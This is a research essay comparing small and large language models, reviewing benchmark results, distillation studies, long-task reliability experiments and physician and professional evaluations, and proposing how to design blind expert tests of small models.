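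Users can also improve accuracy by using more computation. In one method, VibeThinker solves each problem 32 times, picks five key claims from each solution and tries to refute them. Each solution's answer then gets a vote weighted by the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. A single refuted claim cuts the weight to 0.8⁵, or about a third. This method raised the AIME score to 97.1%, but 32 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model can take more computation than one from a far larger model.

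Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers relies on a compact set of procedures, such as searching for a solution and correcting errors, which a small model can hold. They argue that broad knowledge needs many parameters because it consists of many separate facts. VibeThinker scored 16 to 18 points below the large models on GPQA, which fits this idea. But Qwen3.5-4B scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker with only slightly more parameters, so size can't explain the whole shortfall.

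Contest scores also need some caution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) points out that AIME has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, and two runs of the same model can differ by fifteen points. Xu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which removes most of this variation. Leaked questions are harder to rule out. Some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory, and *BeyondBench* (2025) finds that models scoring over 90% on fixed tests score only about 50% on newly generated equivalents. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of words with the tests, but this filter misses reworded problems. AIME also grades only the final number, so a right answer from a faulty argument gets full credit.

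### One recipe at two sizes

A family of models built in the same way gives a clearer view of what size adds. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b with 117 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b with 21 billion. These scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The benchmarks above the fact tests used the highest reasoning setting, and the fact tests allowed no web access:

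| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 2,463 | 2,230 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| Difficult health conversations | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA), right | 16.8% | 6.7% |
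| Short factual questions, wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% |
| Facts about people (PersonQA), right | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| Facts about people, wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The smaller model nearly matched the larger one in contest mathematics and software repair, but answered fewer than half as many short factual questions correctly. It also gave more wrong answers, mainly because it had less factual knowledge. Size had no consistent effect on how often the models declined to answer. The smaller model declined 2% of SimpleQA questions and the larger model 5%, but on PersonQA the smaller model declined 31% and the larger model 21%.

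In mathematics, long reasoning made up for size. The larger model led on AIME 2025 by 50.4% to 37.1% at the lowest reasoning setting, but by less than a point at the highest, where the smaller model wrote over 20,000 tokens per problem on average. Longer reasoning helped the smaller model much less on health questions. Its HealthBench score rose only from 40.4% to 42.5%, while the larger model got 53.0% at its lowest setting. HealthBench is the closest of these tests to expert use, since it consists of realistic conversations with patients and health professionals. It is unclear from the scores whether the smaller model lacked medical facts or applied them less well.

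The design of the two models fits what Jelassi and colleagues found about facts and reasoning. Both have a width of 2,880 and use four experts per token in each layer. The larger model has 36 layers with 128 experts each, while the smaller has 24 layers with 32 experts each. As a result, the larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and its advantage is greatest in factual knowledge.

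However, part of that advantage may come from more training. OpenAI used nearly ten times as much computing time to train the larger model, although it needs only about 1.4 times as much computation per token. The larger model was therefore probably trained on several times more text, which alone would improve its factual recall. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show what a trillion parameters would add.

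The Qwen3.5 models of 2026, which cover a wider range of sizes, show a different pattern. Qwen3.5-4B trails the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model by 12 points on GPQA but by 32 on IMO-AnswerBench, so it falls furthest behind on the hardest reasoning. VibeThinker scores 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, which shows that a model of this size can do much better with specialised training. Small models may therefore be able to reason well about the problems their developers concentrate on, but not by default.

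### A small core that looks things up

If small models can reason but lack facts, a search engine might supply the rest. Karpathy helped to popularise this idea as the "cognitive core". In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke describes it as a model of perhaps 3 billion parameters or fewer, all devoted to reasoning and looking things up. A phone could run it constantly at almost no cost. Goedecke asks why a model that sorts email should compute with weights that store the order of the kings of England, when using a short summary from a search would take far less computation.

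On this view, developers would still need large models. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, expected them to rewrite the training text, and VibeThinker learned from stronger models' solutions.

Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so neatly. People learn a technique from concrete examples before they can apply it generally, and a model without those examples might lose the technique too. Larger models also seem to form more abstract concepts. Goedecke writes that a question about dogs activates only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large model also has recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". VibeThinker is evidence against the strongest form of this objection, but contest mathematics requires a fairly small body of theorems, which even a model with 3 billion parameters can store alongside the techniques.

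There is also Jackson's objection that a model needs stored knowledge to search well, and it may need such knowledge to judge what it finds. OpenAI's results with and without tools offer a partial test:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, no tools | gpt-oss-120b, tools | gpt-oss-20b, no tools | gpt-oss-20b, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1% | 80.9% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 17.3% |

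On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools cut the smaller model's deficit from 4.0 points to 1.7. On GPQA they cut it only from 8.6 to 6.7. The GPQA result supports the objection, because its questions are ones that most skilled people from other fields got wrong even with web access. Finding a relevant page is not enough for someone who can't tell whether it answers the question.

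The comparison is partial because OpenAI doesn't specify which tools the models used. The gpt-oss models can use a web browser and a Python environment, so some of the improvement may come from calculation. OpenAI notes that browsing tends to reduce made-up answers, but gives no SimpleQA scores with browsing, so it's unclear how far browsing closes the gap in factual knowledge.

Small models do well when they are given the right text, as in Jin's experiments, but have difficulty finding it themselves. Benchmark questions usually name what the model has to look up, while a specialist's question may not. Only a user with specialist training can supply the missing term and check the result.

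### Small models as students

Since small reasoning models depend on stronger teachers, it matters how much they can learn from them. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this with ten student models and 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each student on short solutions and another on long ones, in which the teacher reconsidered its steps. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

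| Student | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from the short solutions, and larger ones learned more from the long solutions. Llama models followed the same pattern. The smallest Qwen student also did better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, scoring 20.4 compared with 16.9. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the teacher's size made almost no difference.

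Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They suspect that small students lack the mathematical knowledge needed to learn from long solutions, because the gap was narrower for a 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics. Training on long solutions mostly changed how often the students used words such as "wait" and "but", much as the copies of ChatGPT picked up its style. A mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones worked best for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, raising its average score to 45.9.

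Later results suggest that the gap depends on the training method as well as on size. VibeThinker has 3 billion parameters, and its developers chose to train it on hard problems with solutions longer than 5,000 tokens. When they limited the length of its reasoning early in its practice stage, its performance fell and never fully recovered. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports 83.3% on AIME 2025 for a 4-billion-parameter student that learned from long solutions chosen to suit it. Li and colleagues trained on only 7,500 problems, twice each, so a small model may need more practice, or better-chosen examples, before long reasoning helps.

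### Many steps without a mistake

Expert work often takes many steps, and a model that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete without error half the time is:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error, is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A test with single-step questions would show a difference of less than one percentage point between two such models.

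*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a task that requires neither stored facts nor planning. The prompt contained a dictionary of many common words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "grape" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −28.

Researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger models continued for far more turns without a mistake. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models also lasted longer when the researchers let them reason before each answer. Combining several answers from a smaller model did not give the same benefit.

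Since the prompt supplied every fact, the larger models' advantage cannot have come from what they had memorised. This is some of the best evidence that size helps with more than storing facts. But the rule was simple and the models already knew it, so the experiment measured how reliably they applied it, not whether they could find a better one. Liu and Gore's theory of interference would also predict occasional slips of this kind in smaller models.

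Accuracy also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models' earlier mistakes were causing later ones, so they edited the record of previous turns to include more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn when the record had no errors, but adding errors still reduced their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. A small reasoning model may therefore be safer for a specialist in a long conversation than a large model that answers immediately. If a model does not reason before answering, removing the earlier turns helps.

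*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is less encouraging about size, finding that on arithmetic and algorithmic problems each additional parameter improved capability by less than the one before. The two findings are compatible, because doubling from 16 to 32 billion parameters can help as much as doubling from 8 to 16 billion, even though it adds twice as many parameters. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four model sizes per family and did not try to fit a scaling law. They caution that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and that fine-tuning might change the results.

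### A narrow model against large general ones

A small model has the best chance of beating large ones when its developers train it for one kind of task. VibeThinker's results in programming contests are a well-documented example. Xu and colleagues gave it the problems from eight contests that the website LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, too recently for most training sets to include them. It wrote four programs for each of the 32 problems, and a program counted only if it passed all of LeetCode's hidden tests on its first submission:

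| Model | Programs that passed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 127 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 |
| GLM-5 | 98 |

Because the problems were new, simple recall is unlikely to explain the results. Small differences in the table mean little, because there were only 32 separate problems and the comparison scores came from LeetCode's public ranking, where the models may have run under different conditions. But VibeThinker's lead of 25 programs over GLM-5, which has about 250 times as many parameters, is too large to dismiss as chance.

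The contests suited VibeThinker's training unusually well. A LeetCode problem includes all the information needed to solve it, has a short solution, and comes with tests that check whether the program works. VibeThinker was trained on problems of the same type, with the same kind of automatic check. The contest problems were new but of a familiar kind, so the result is weaker evidence of broad generalisation than the paper's description of them as "out-of-distribution" suggests.

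Xu and colleagues also tested whether VibeThinker follows instructions, and it did well, scoring 93.4% on the IFEval benchmark. They did not test it on closed-book facts, on changes to a large existing program, or in long conversations where the user keeps revising the request. An engineer maintaining a hospital's booking system has to work out what the staff actually need, notice which old code a change will break, and decide when the work is finished. LeetCode problems don't test any of these skills, so the engineer can learn little from VibeThinker's 123 programs about how well it would do this job.

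## What specialists find when they judge models

The most direct test of whether small models fail under expert use would have specialists work for many turns with each of two models, one large and one small, from the same family, without knowing which is which. No published study seems to have done this, so the evidence for the claim is indirect and comes mostly from specialists who graded single answers or finished documents.

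For *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, and others used one of several models, including two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama. Those who used the 34-billion-parameter version as a chat assistant finished a task 22.8% faster on average than those who used the 7-billion-parameter version. That estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%), and the number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between the two groups.

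Programmers worked faster with the larger model but rated it less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for the smaller one, when Mozannar and colleagues pooled the results for the chat and autocomplete versions. The larger model's chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five, and its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code.

One complaint about the smaller chat model was that it could not refer back to earlier messages, the kind of weakness that long use should reveal. But 80% of the participants were students, each participant used only one model, and even the 34-billion-parameter model was small for its time. So the experiment is weak evidence about how a specialist would fare with a small model instead of a very large one.

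### Physicians' criteria for medical answers

HealthBench, the collection of health conversations on which OpenAI's two open models differed so much, scores answers against criteria written by physicians. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes one thing to look for in an answer and carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For a message about chest pain, one criterion might add points for advice to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for advice to wait until morning.

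GPT-4.1 checks the answers against the criteria. The technology news site The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians set the points without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. A high score therefore means an answer contains what particular physicians wanted, which may differ from what the best evidence supports.

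OpenAI published these scores, in percent, with its open models in August 2025. The last column covers only criteria that at least two physicians had validated:

| Model | All conversations | Difficult conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
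| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |

Newer small models beat older large ones here. The cheaper o4-mini beats the older o1 in every column, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. gpt-oss-20b, which has 21 billion parameters, beats GPT-4o by more than ten points on the full set. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion. Part of that lead may come from gpt-oss-20b reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4o does not do.

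The small model, gpt-oss-20b, scored higher than GPT-4o overall but did worse on the consensus criteria, which are the requirements that physicians agreed about. On those criteria, gpt-oss-20b fell 17.4 points short of a perfect score and GPT-4o fell 11.3 points short. A clinic that looked only at the total could therefore choose the riskier model.

The gap between sizes also varies a lot between developers' training recipes. Wizwand's *LLM Evaluation on HealthBench (test)*, a leaderboard of collected results, lists GPT-5 at 62.6 and GPT-5 mini at 61.7. If those figures are right, the smaller model scores only 0.9 points lower on this test, whereas gpt-oss-20b scored 15 points below the larger gpt-oss model.

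OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, in April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which a model writes the next reply to a clinician, with scores adjusted for length because length can sway an automatic grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses.

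Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. These are all leading models, so the results are little evidence of how small ones perform. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians. That 11-point gain came from the setup around the model and is larger than GPT-5.4's lead over any rival except Grok, so a comparison of model sizes would have to keep the setup the same.

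### The worst of several answers

All these scores are averages. A physician who asks once may get an answer far worse than the average, so a test should also record the worst of several attempts. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on a related task, automating medical assessments. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. A conventional test with a single run could have ranked such a model among the best.

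*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used ten variants of each request and counted a model as reliable on a request only if it complied with all ten. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 complied with 96% of ordinary requests and was reliable on 88%, while Qwen3-32B complied with 83% and was reliable on 40%. If failures were independent, a model with 83% accuracy would comply with all ten variants only 16% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so 40% of the time, so its failures must cluster on particular requests, and a specialist whose work involves such requests would see it fail repeatedly.

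Those two models differed by 13 points on average accuracy and 48 on reliability. We would expect this if small models can match large ones on ordinary tests but still disappoint in long use. But different companies trained them, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5. Measuring several sizes of one model family in the same way would be much more informative.

### Blind comparisons of professional work

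*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, compares finished work rather than grading replies as HealthBench does. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real assignments from 44 occupations into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and often files. The finished work includes spreadsheets, slide decks and technical drawings. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

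For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled results from models and from a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed on which result was better 71% of the time. Graders could sometimes guess the source, for instance because Grok's output occasionally included its name.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to produce promised files or use the data provided. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and all the models' work sometimes contained invented data or miscalculations. Prompting GPT-5 to check its layouts raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Experts therefore respond to presentation as well as content, as crowdworkers do, though presentation is part of the job when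 the task is a slide deck for a client.

Only one of OpenAI's models in the comparison was a small version, o4-mini. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated whether each model would save a professional time, on the assumption that the professional tries it once, reviews the result and does the work alone if it is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Reviewing the model's work took 109 minutes on average, while a professional working without help needed 404 minutes. The model itself took only a few minutes, so it has to win in about 27% of cases before using it saves any time.

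| Model | Win rate | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

The small model, o4-mini, won more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o and about 6 points less often than o3, which came out at the same time. The gap with o3 is modest, but it matters because o4-mini is barely above the break-even point. A specialist spends the same time checking the output however cheap the model is. The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the review misses.

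Patwardhan and colleagues measured how serious such mistakes were only for GPT-5. They took the work that had lost to a human's and showed it to other experts, who rated about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic (3% as catastrophic) and preferred it to the human's work in 23% of cases. A similar breakdown for o4-mini would show whether a small model fails more badly as well as more often.

These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. The win rates of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly with release date, so current models probably do much better, and the order of small and large models may have changed. The tasks also come with full instructions and allow no conversation. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Specialists often give incomplete instructions, and nobody has reported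 whether this reduces the performance of small models more than that of large ones.

### What changes when people work with the model

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, an early study of mathematicians' conversations with models, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked participants, from undergraduates to professors, to prove university-level theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. The participants didn't know which model they were using. They rated each reply for mathematical correctness and for helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 6.

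Ratings for correctness and helpfulness usually rose together, but not always. One GPT-4 reply got 2 for correctness because it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem it needed. Other replies were entirely correct but too wordy to help much. Ratings tended to fall as a conversation went on, and some participants got stuck in what Collins and colleagues call "frustration cycles", repeatedly correcting the model without success.

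These models are long out of date, and their mistakes in algebra are not evidence about current ones. The experiment also did not isolate size, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 for conversation more than it had InstructGPT. The separate ratings are still useful, because a flawed answer can help a mathematician who recognises its one good idea but mislead a student who trusts the whole proof. An expert may therefore benefit from a small model that would be unsafe for a beginner.

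Later experiments measured the work professionals produced with a model's help. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work alone or with one of 13 models. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators using it worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had been slow on a first task without AI cut their time by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for those who had been fast.

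In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and this time better models did not lead to better work. On tasks of analysis and writing, the average grades were:

| Who did the work | Grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
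| Professionals with any model | about 4.35 |

The professionals improved weak models' drafts and made those of strong models worse. Merali suggests that people can only improve work that is slightly better than their own. Similarly, The Decoder reports that in HealthBench, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the best models alone scored higher than physicians alone.

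This complicates the claim about expert use, because if users repair a weak model's errors and spoil a strong model's good work, the finished documents can look equally good although the models differ greatly. Someone who graded only the documents would conclude that size didn't matter. The professionals were not necessarily leading specialists, since Merali recruited most of them through an online research platform and required only a year's experience. A more expert user who could tell that a draft deserved a 6 might have left it alone.

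Neither experiment measured the effect of parameter count directly, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and the models came from different companies and years. The tasks were also short, averaging about 10 minutes in the first experiment and 26 in the second.

### Larger models that answer when they should decline

The best-known evidence against large models concerns their errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information such as schedules. They wrote 15 versions of each prompt and classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

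As expected, larger models gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions. The share of wrong answers did not fall, and it rose considerably among models not trained to follow instructions. The hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues use the term, also grew with scale.

For some of these models, scale mostly means parameter count. The four sizes of the original GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the BLOOM models were trained on 350 to 366 billion. Much of what Zhou and colleagues count as avoidance in models without instruction training, including the small ones, is text that doesn't answer the question, rather than an admission of ignorance. A larger model that gives a plausible wrong answer instead is more dangerous, because a user can see at once that nonsense is useless.

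In a second experiment, people judged whether the models' replies were correct. They often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered difficult. The only questions on which they rarely made this mistake were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which anyone can check. Most participants were not experts, so the result doesn't show how many errors specialists would miss in their own field. It does suggest that a capable model's errors are hard to notice for anyone working slightly outside their expertise.

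Newer models still have the problem, but it is less closely tied to size. Zhou and colleagues separately collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These anecdotes do not show how often the faults occur. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about concepts that do not exist. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally better at declining to answer, up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model invented answers far more often. The largest Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, showed a similar jump.

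Further training in a specialist subject did not reliably help either. Google's medical model MedGemma declined to answer more often than the general Gemma 3, but specialised versions of Mistral gave more invented answers than the original. As with Bojie Li's obscure facts, whether a model declines a question it can't answer seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a different disadvantage of size, which develops within a single reply. Chakrabarti compared the probabilities that a model and a stronger model gave to each token. Larger models started up to seven times closer to the stronger one but deteriorated up to 39 times more within a reply. After one invented statement they were more likely to produce another, and much of this risk did not show up in the model's own uncertainty. A common warning signal, which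 checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning, went off about 30% less often in this state, even though there were nearly four times as many inventions.

That may not contradict the finding by Sinha and colleagues that larger models kept a running total correct for longer, because Sinha's prompts supplied every fact, while Chakrabarti's models had to produce facts in free text. Part of Chakrabarti's analysis also covers only models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to a trillion. A specialist who reads a strong opening paragraph can't assume that the fifth will be as good.

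### The "big model smell"

Some people who use many models say that the largest ones have a quality that benchmarks miss, which they call "big model smell". In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern (2025) writes that this quality may be hard to beat in creative work and that "high-end intellectual work" may need large models. Gwern also warns that small models tend to give the same few kinds of answer, a fault known as mode collapse, which makes them poor at proposing varied ideas for a writer to choose from. Gwern expects people to adopt small models because they are cheap and easy to run, and not to notice what they have lost.

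This testimony from an experienced user is a reason to run an experiment, but it cannot replace one. People who report the smell usually know which model they are using and what it costs, and the largest models often have the newest training as well. Mozannar's experiment with programmers also shows that impressions of helpfulness can be wrong, though there they favoured the smaller model.

There is little evidence comparing models on creative tasks, and it is mixed. *MultiVerse* (2025) used automatic grading to compare models in multi-turn conversations involving images and text. Larger models generally did better, but in the Qwen2.5-VL family, the 72-billion-parameter version was stronger than the 7-billion-parameter version in mathematics and programming and weaker in creative tasks. An automatic grader may well miss the qualities that Gwern values, so this result is evidence against the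 testimony but does not refute it.

Blind trials could confirm "big model smell" if writers still preferred the larger of two unlabelled models, from the same family and with the same training, after working with both long enough to see their habits. Gwern's warning about a lack of variety is easier to check, because a researcher can ask each model for a hundred story ideas and count how many are really different. Running this test before and after chat training would show whether the sameness comes from the models' size or from that training.

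## How to design an expert test of a small model

Researchers testing small models under sustained expert use can borrow much from a recent study of medical AI, although it did not compare model sizes. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers, mostly to questions that other physicians had asked an AI tool at work. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty. The two answers appeared in random order with identical formatting, and nothing showed which system had written them. However, the study left out follow-up questions, so each comparison covered only one exchange, and physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison.

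### Choosing and running the models

Ideally, the two models come from one family, share their training text and methods, and neither was trained on the other's outputs. Few current families meet these conditions. Even OpenAI's two gpt-oss models received very different amounts of training. Researchers can at least list the known differences and test three or four sizes instead of two, since a steady trend across sizes is harder to attribute to a fault in one model's training.

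Companies that host open models sometimes serve quantised copies, so researchers should run both models themselves at the same precision. Marchisio and colleagues found that human raters noticed damage from quantisation that automatic tests mostly missed. Both models also need the same instructions, tools and limit on reasoning. The chat window should delay the faster model's replies to match the slower one's, because speed can reveal which model is smaller and influence ratings.

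Feng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero to make the answers repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour. It is better to keep the setting users will have and ask some questions several times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

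### Recruiting specialists and collecting problems

Specialists are hard to recruit. The company that ran Feng's survey emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed it, although it had at most 18 questions. A test that takes many hours will probably need paid working time and the support of an employer or professional body.

The specialists should bring problems from their own work and write them down before trying either model. Suppose a small and a large model each fail a random 20% of attempts. If a specialist brings only problems that the small model has already failed, and those failures are counted in the results, the small model scores 0% and the large one about 80%, even though they are equally good. Running the small model again on the same problems would raise its score to about 80%.

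Feng's study may have a similar bias. Its questions came from users of OpenEvidence, the specialised medical tool that won the comparison, and physicians may bring it the questions it handles well. OpenEvidence also ran the survey. On questions from HealthBench, which the company had not supplied, its lead in accuracy (wins minus losses) fell from 24.7 to 14.1 percentage points.

Problems from private work are less likely than exam questions to appear in the training text, but they may still resemble textbook cases. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this. The researchers asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4 was nearly always right for some values of N and M and almost never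 right for others. The models reliably answered easier control questions about the same family, so they could read the problem and do the arithmetic. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on problems of this type, its score rose from zero to a high level, which shows how leaked questions can make a model look capable.

Specialists can write several versions of a problem, changing details that do not affect its difficulty, and add an easier control question. Nezhurina and colleagues ran each version of their problem at least 30 times. If the answers are short enough for a program to check, researchers can repeat the runs without using the specialists' time.

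### Hiding which model is which

Removing the models' names may not be enough to hide which model wrote which answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise which model had written a text. It distinguished the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with 83.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For four models from different companies, telling the models to avoid lists and bold text lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%. The program was trained on 10,000 texts per model, far more than a specialist would read, but a specialist who already uses one of the models every day might recognise it.

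Researchers should therefore ask specialists to guess which model is larger and give their reasons. Medical trials use a measure called Bang's blinding index for this, which is

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants

The index is about 0 when people guess at random and 1 when everyone guesses correctly. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a group as unblinded at 0.2 or above. If 18 of 32 specialists guess correctly, 8 guess wrongly and 6 don't know, the index is 0.31.

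Specialists may identify the smaller model by its errors, so a high index does not prove bias. Asking them to guess which model it is after the first few turns, and again at the end, helps separate recognising its style from judging its quality.

### Why the conversations should be long

If a share e of answers contains a serious error and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is:

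P(no serious error) = (1 − e)^n

If a model makes a serious error in 2% of turns, 90% of people who try it for five turns will see none. That share falls to 36% at 50 turns and 5% at 150, so a model can easily seem reliable in a short trial but make serious errors when a specialist uses it for longer.

Errors may instead cluster in certain subjects. Suppose that in one conversation out of ten, 11% of answers contain a serious error, and in the rest only 1% do. The average is still 2%, but more testers see no error:

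| Turns | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 91% |
| 50 | 36% | 54% |
| 150 | 5% | 20% |

In the extreme case, a model always fails on 2% of subjects and never on the others. Then 98% of testers who each stay on one subject will see no errors, however long they continue. A test therefore needs many subjects as well as many turns.

The test needs long conversations, not just many short ones, because models get worse when a task extends over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in a single message or one detail at a time. Average performance was about 90% with the single message and 65% when the details came gradually. The models tended to guess the missing details, propose a solution too early and then rely on it.

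Newer models have the same weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found that accuracy across eight models fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when they spread a task over several turns. Accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, which should have left the answer the same. Averaged equally over the four types of task, the loss was about 19 points for Qwen3-8B and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. These models come from different companies, so size may not be the reason for the difference. It would still be useful to include a withdrawn change in an expert test.

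An early error can also make later ones more likely, as Sinha's experiment with running totals suggested. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about videos. Final accuracy was 75.3% when the model had given no earlier wrong answers, 58.8% after one and 34.6% after four or more. These figures cover only questions that the same model could answer in a single turn, but harder questions may still cause both the early and the final errors, so the figures do not prove that the early errors led to the final ones.

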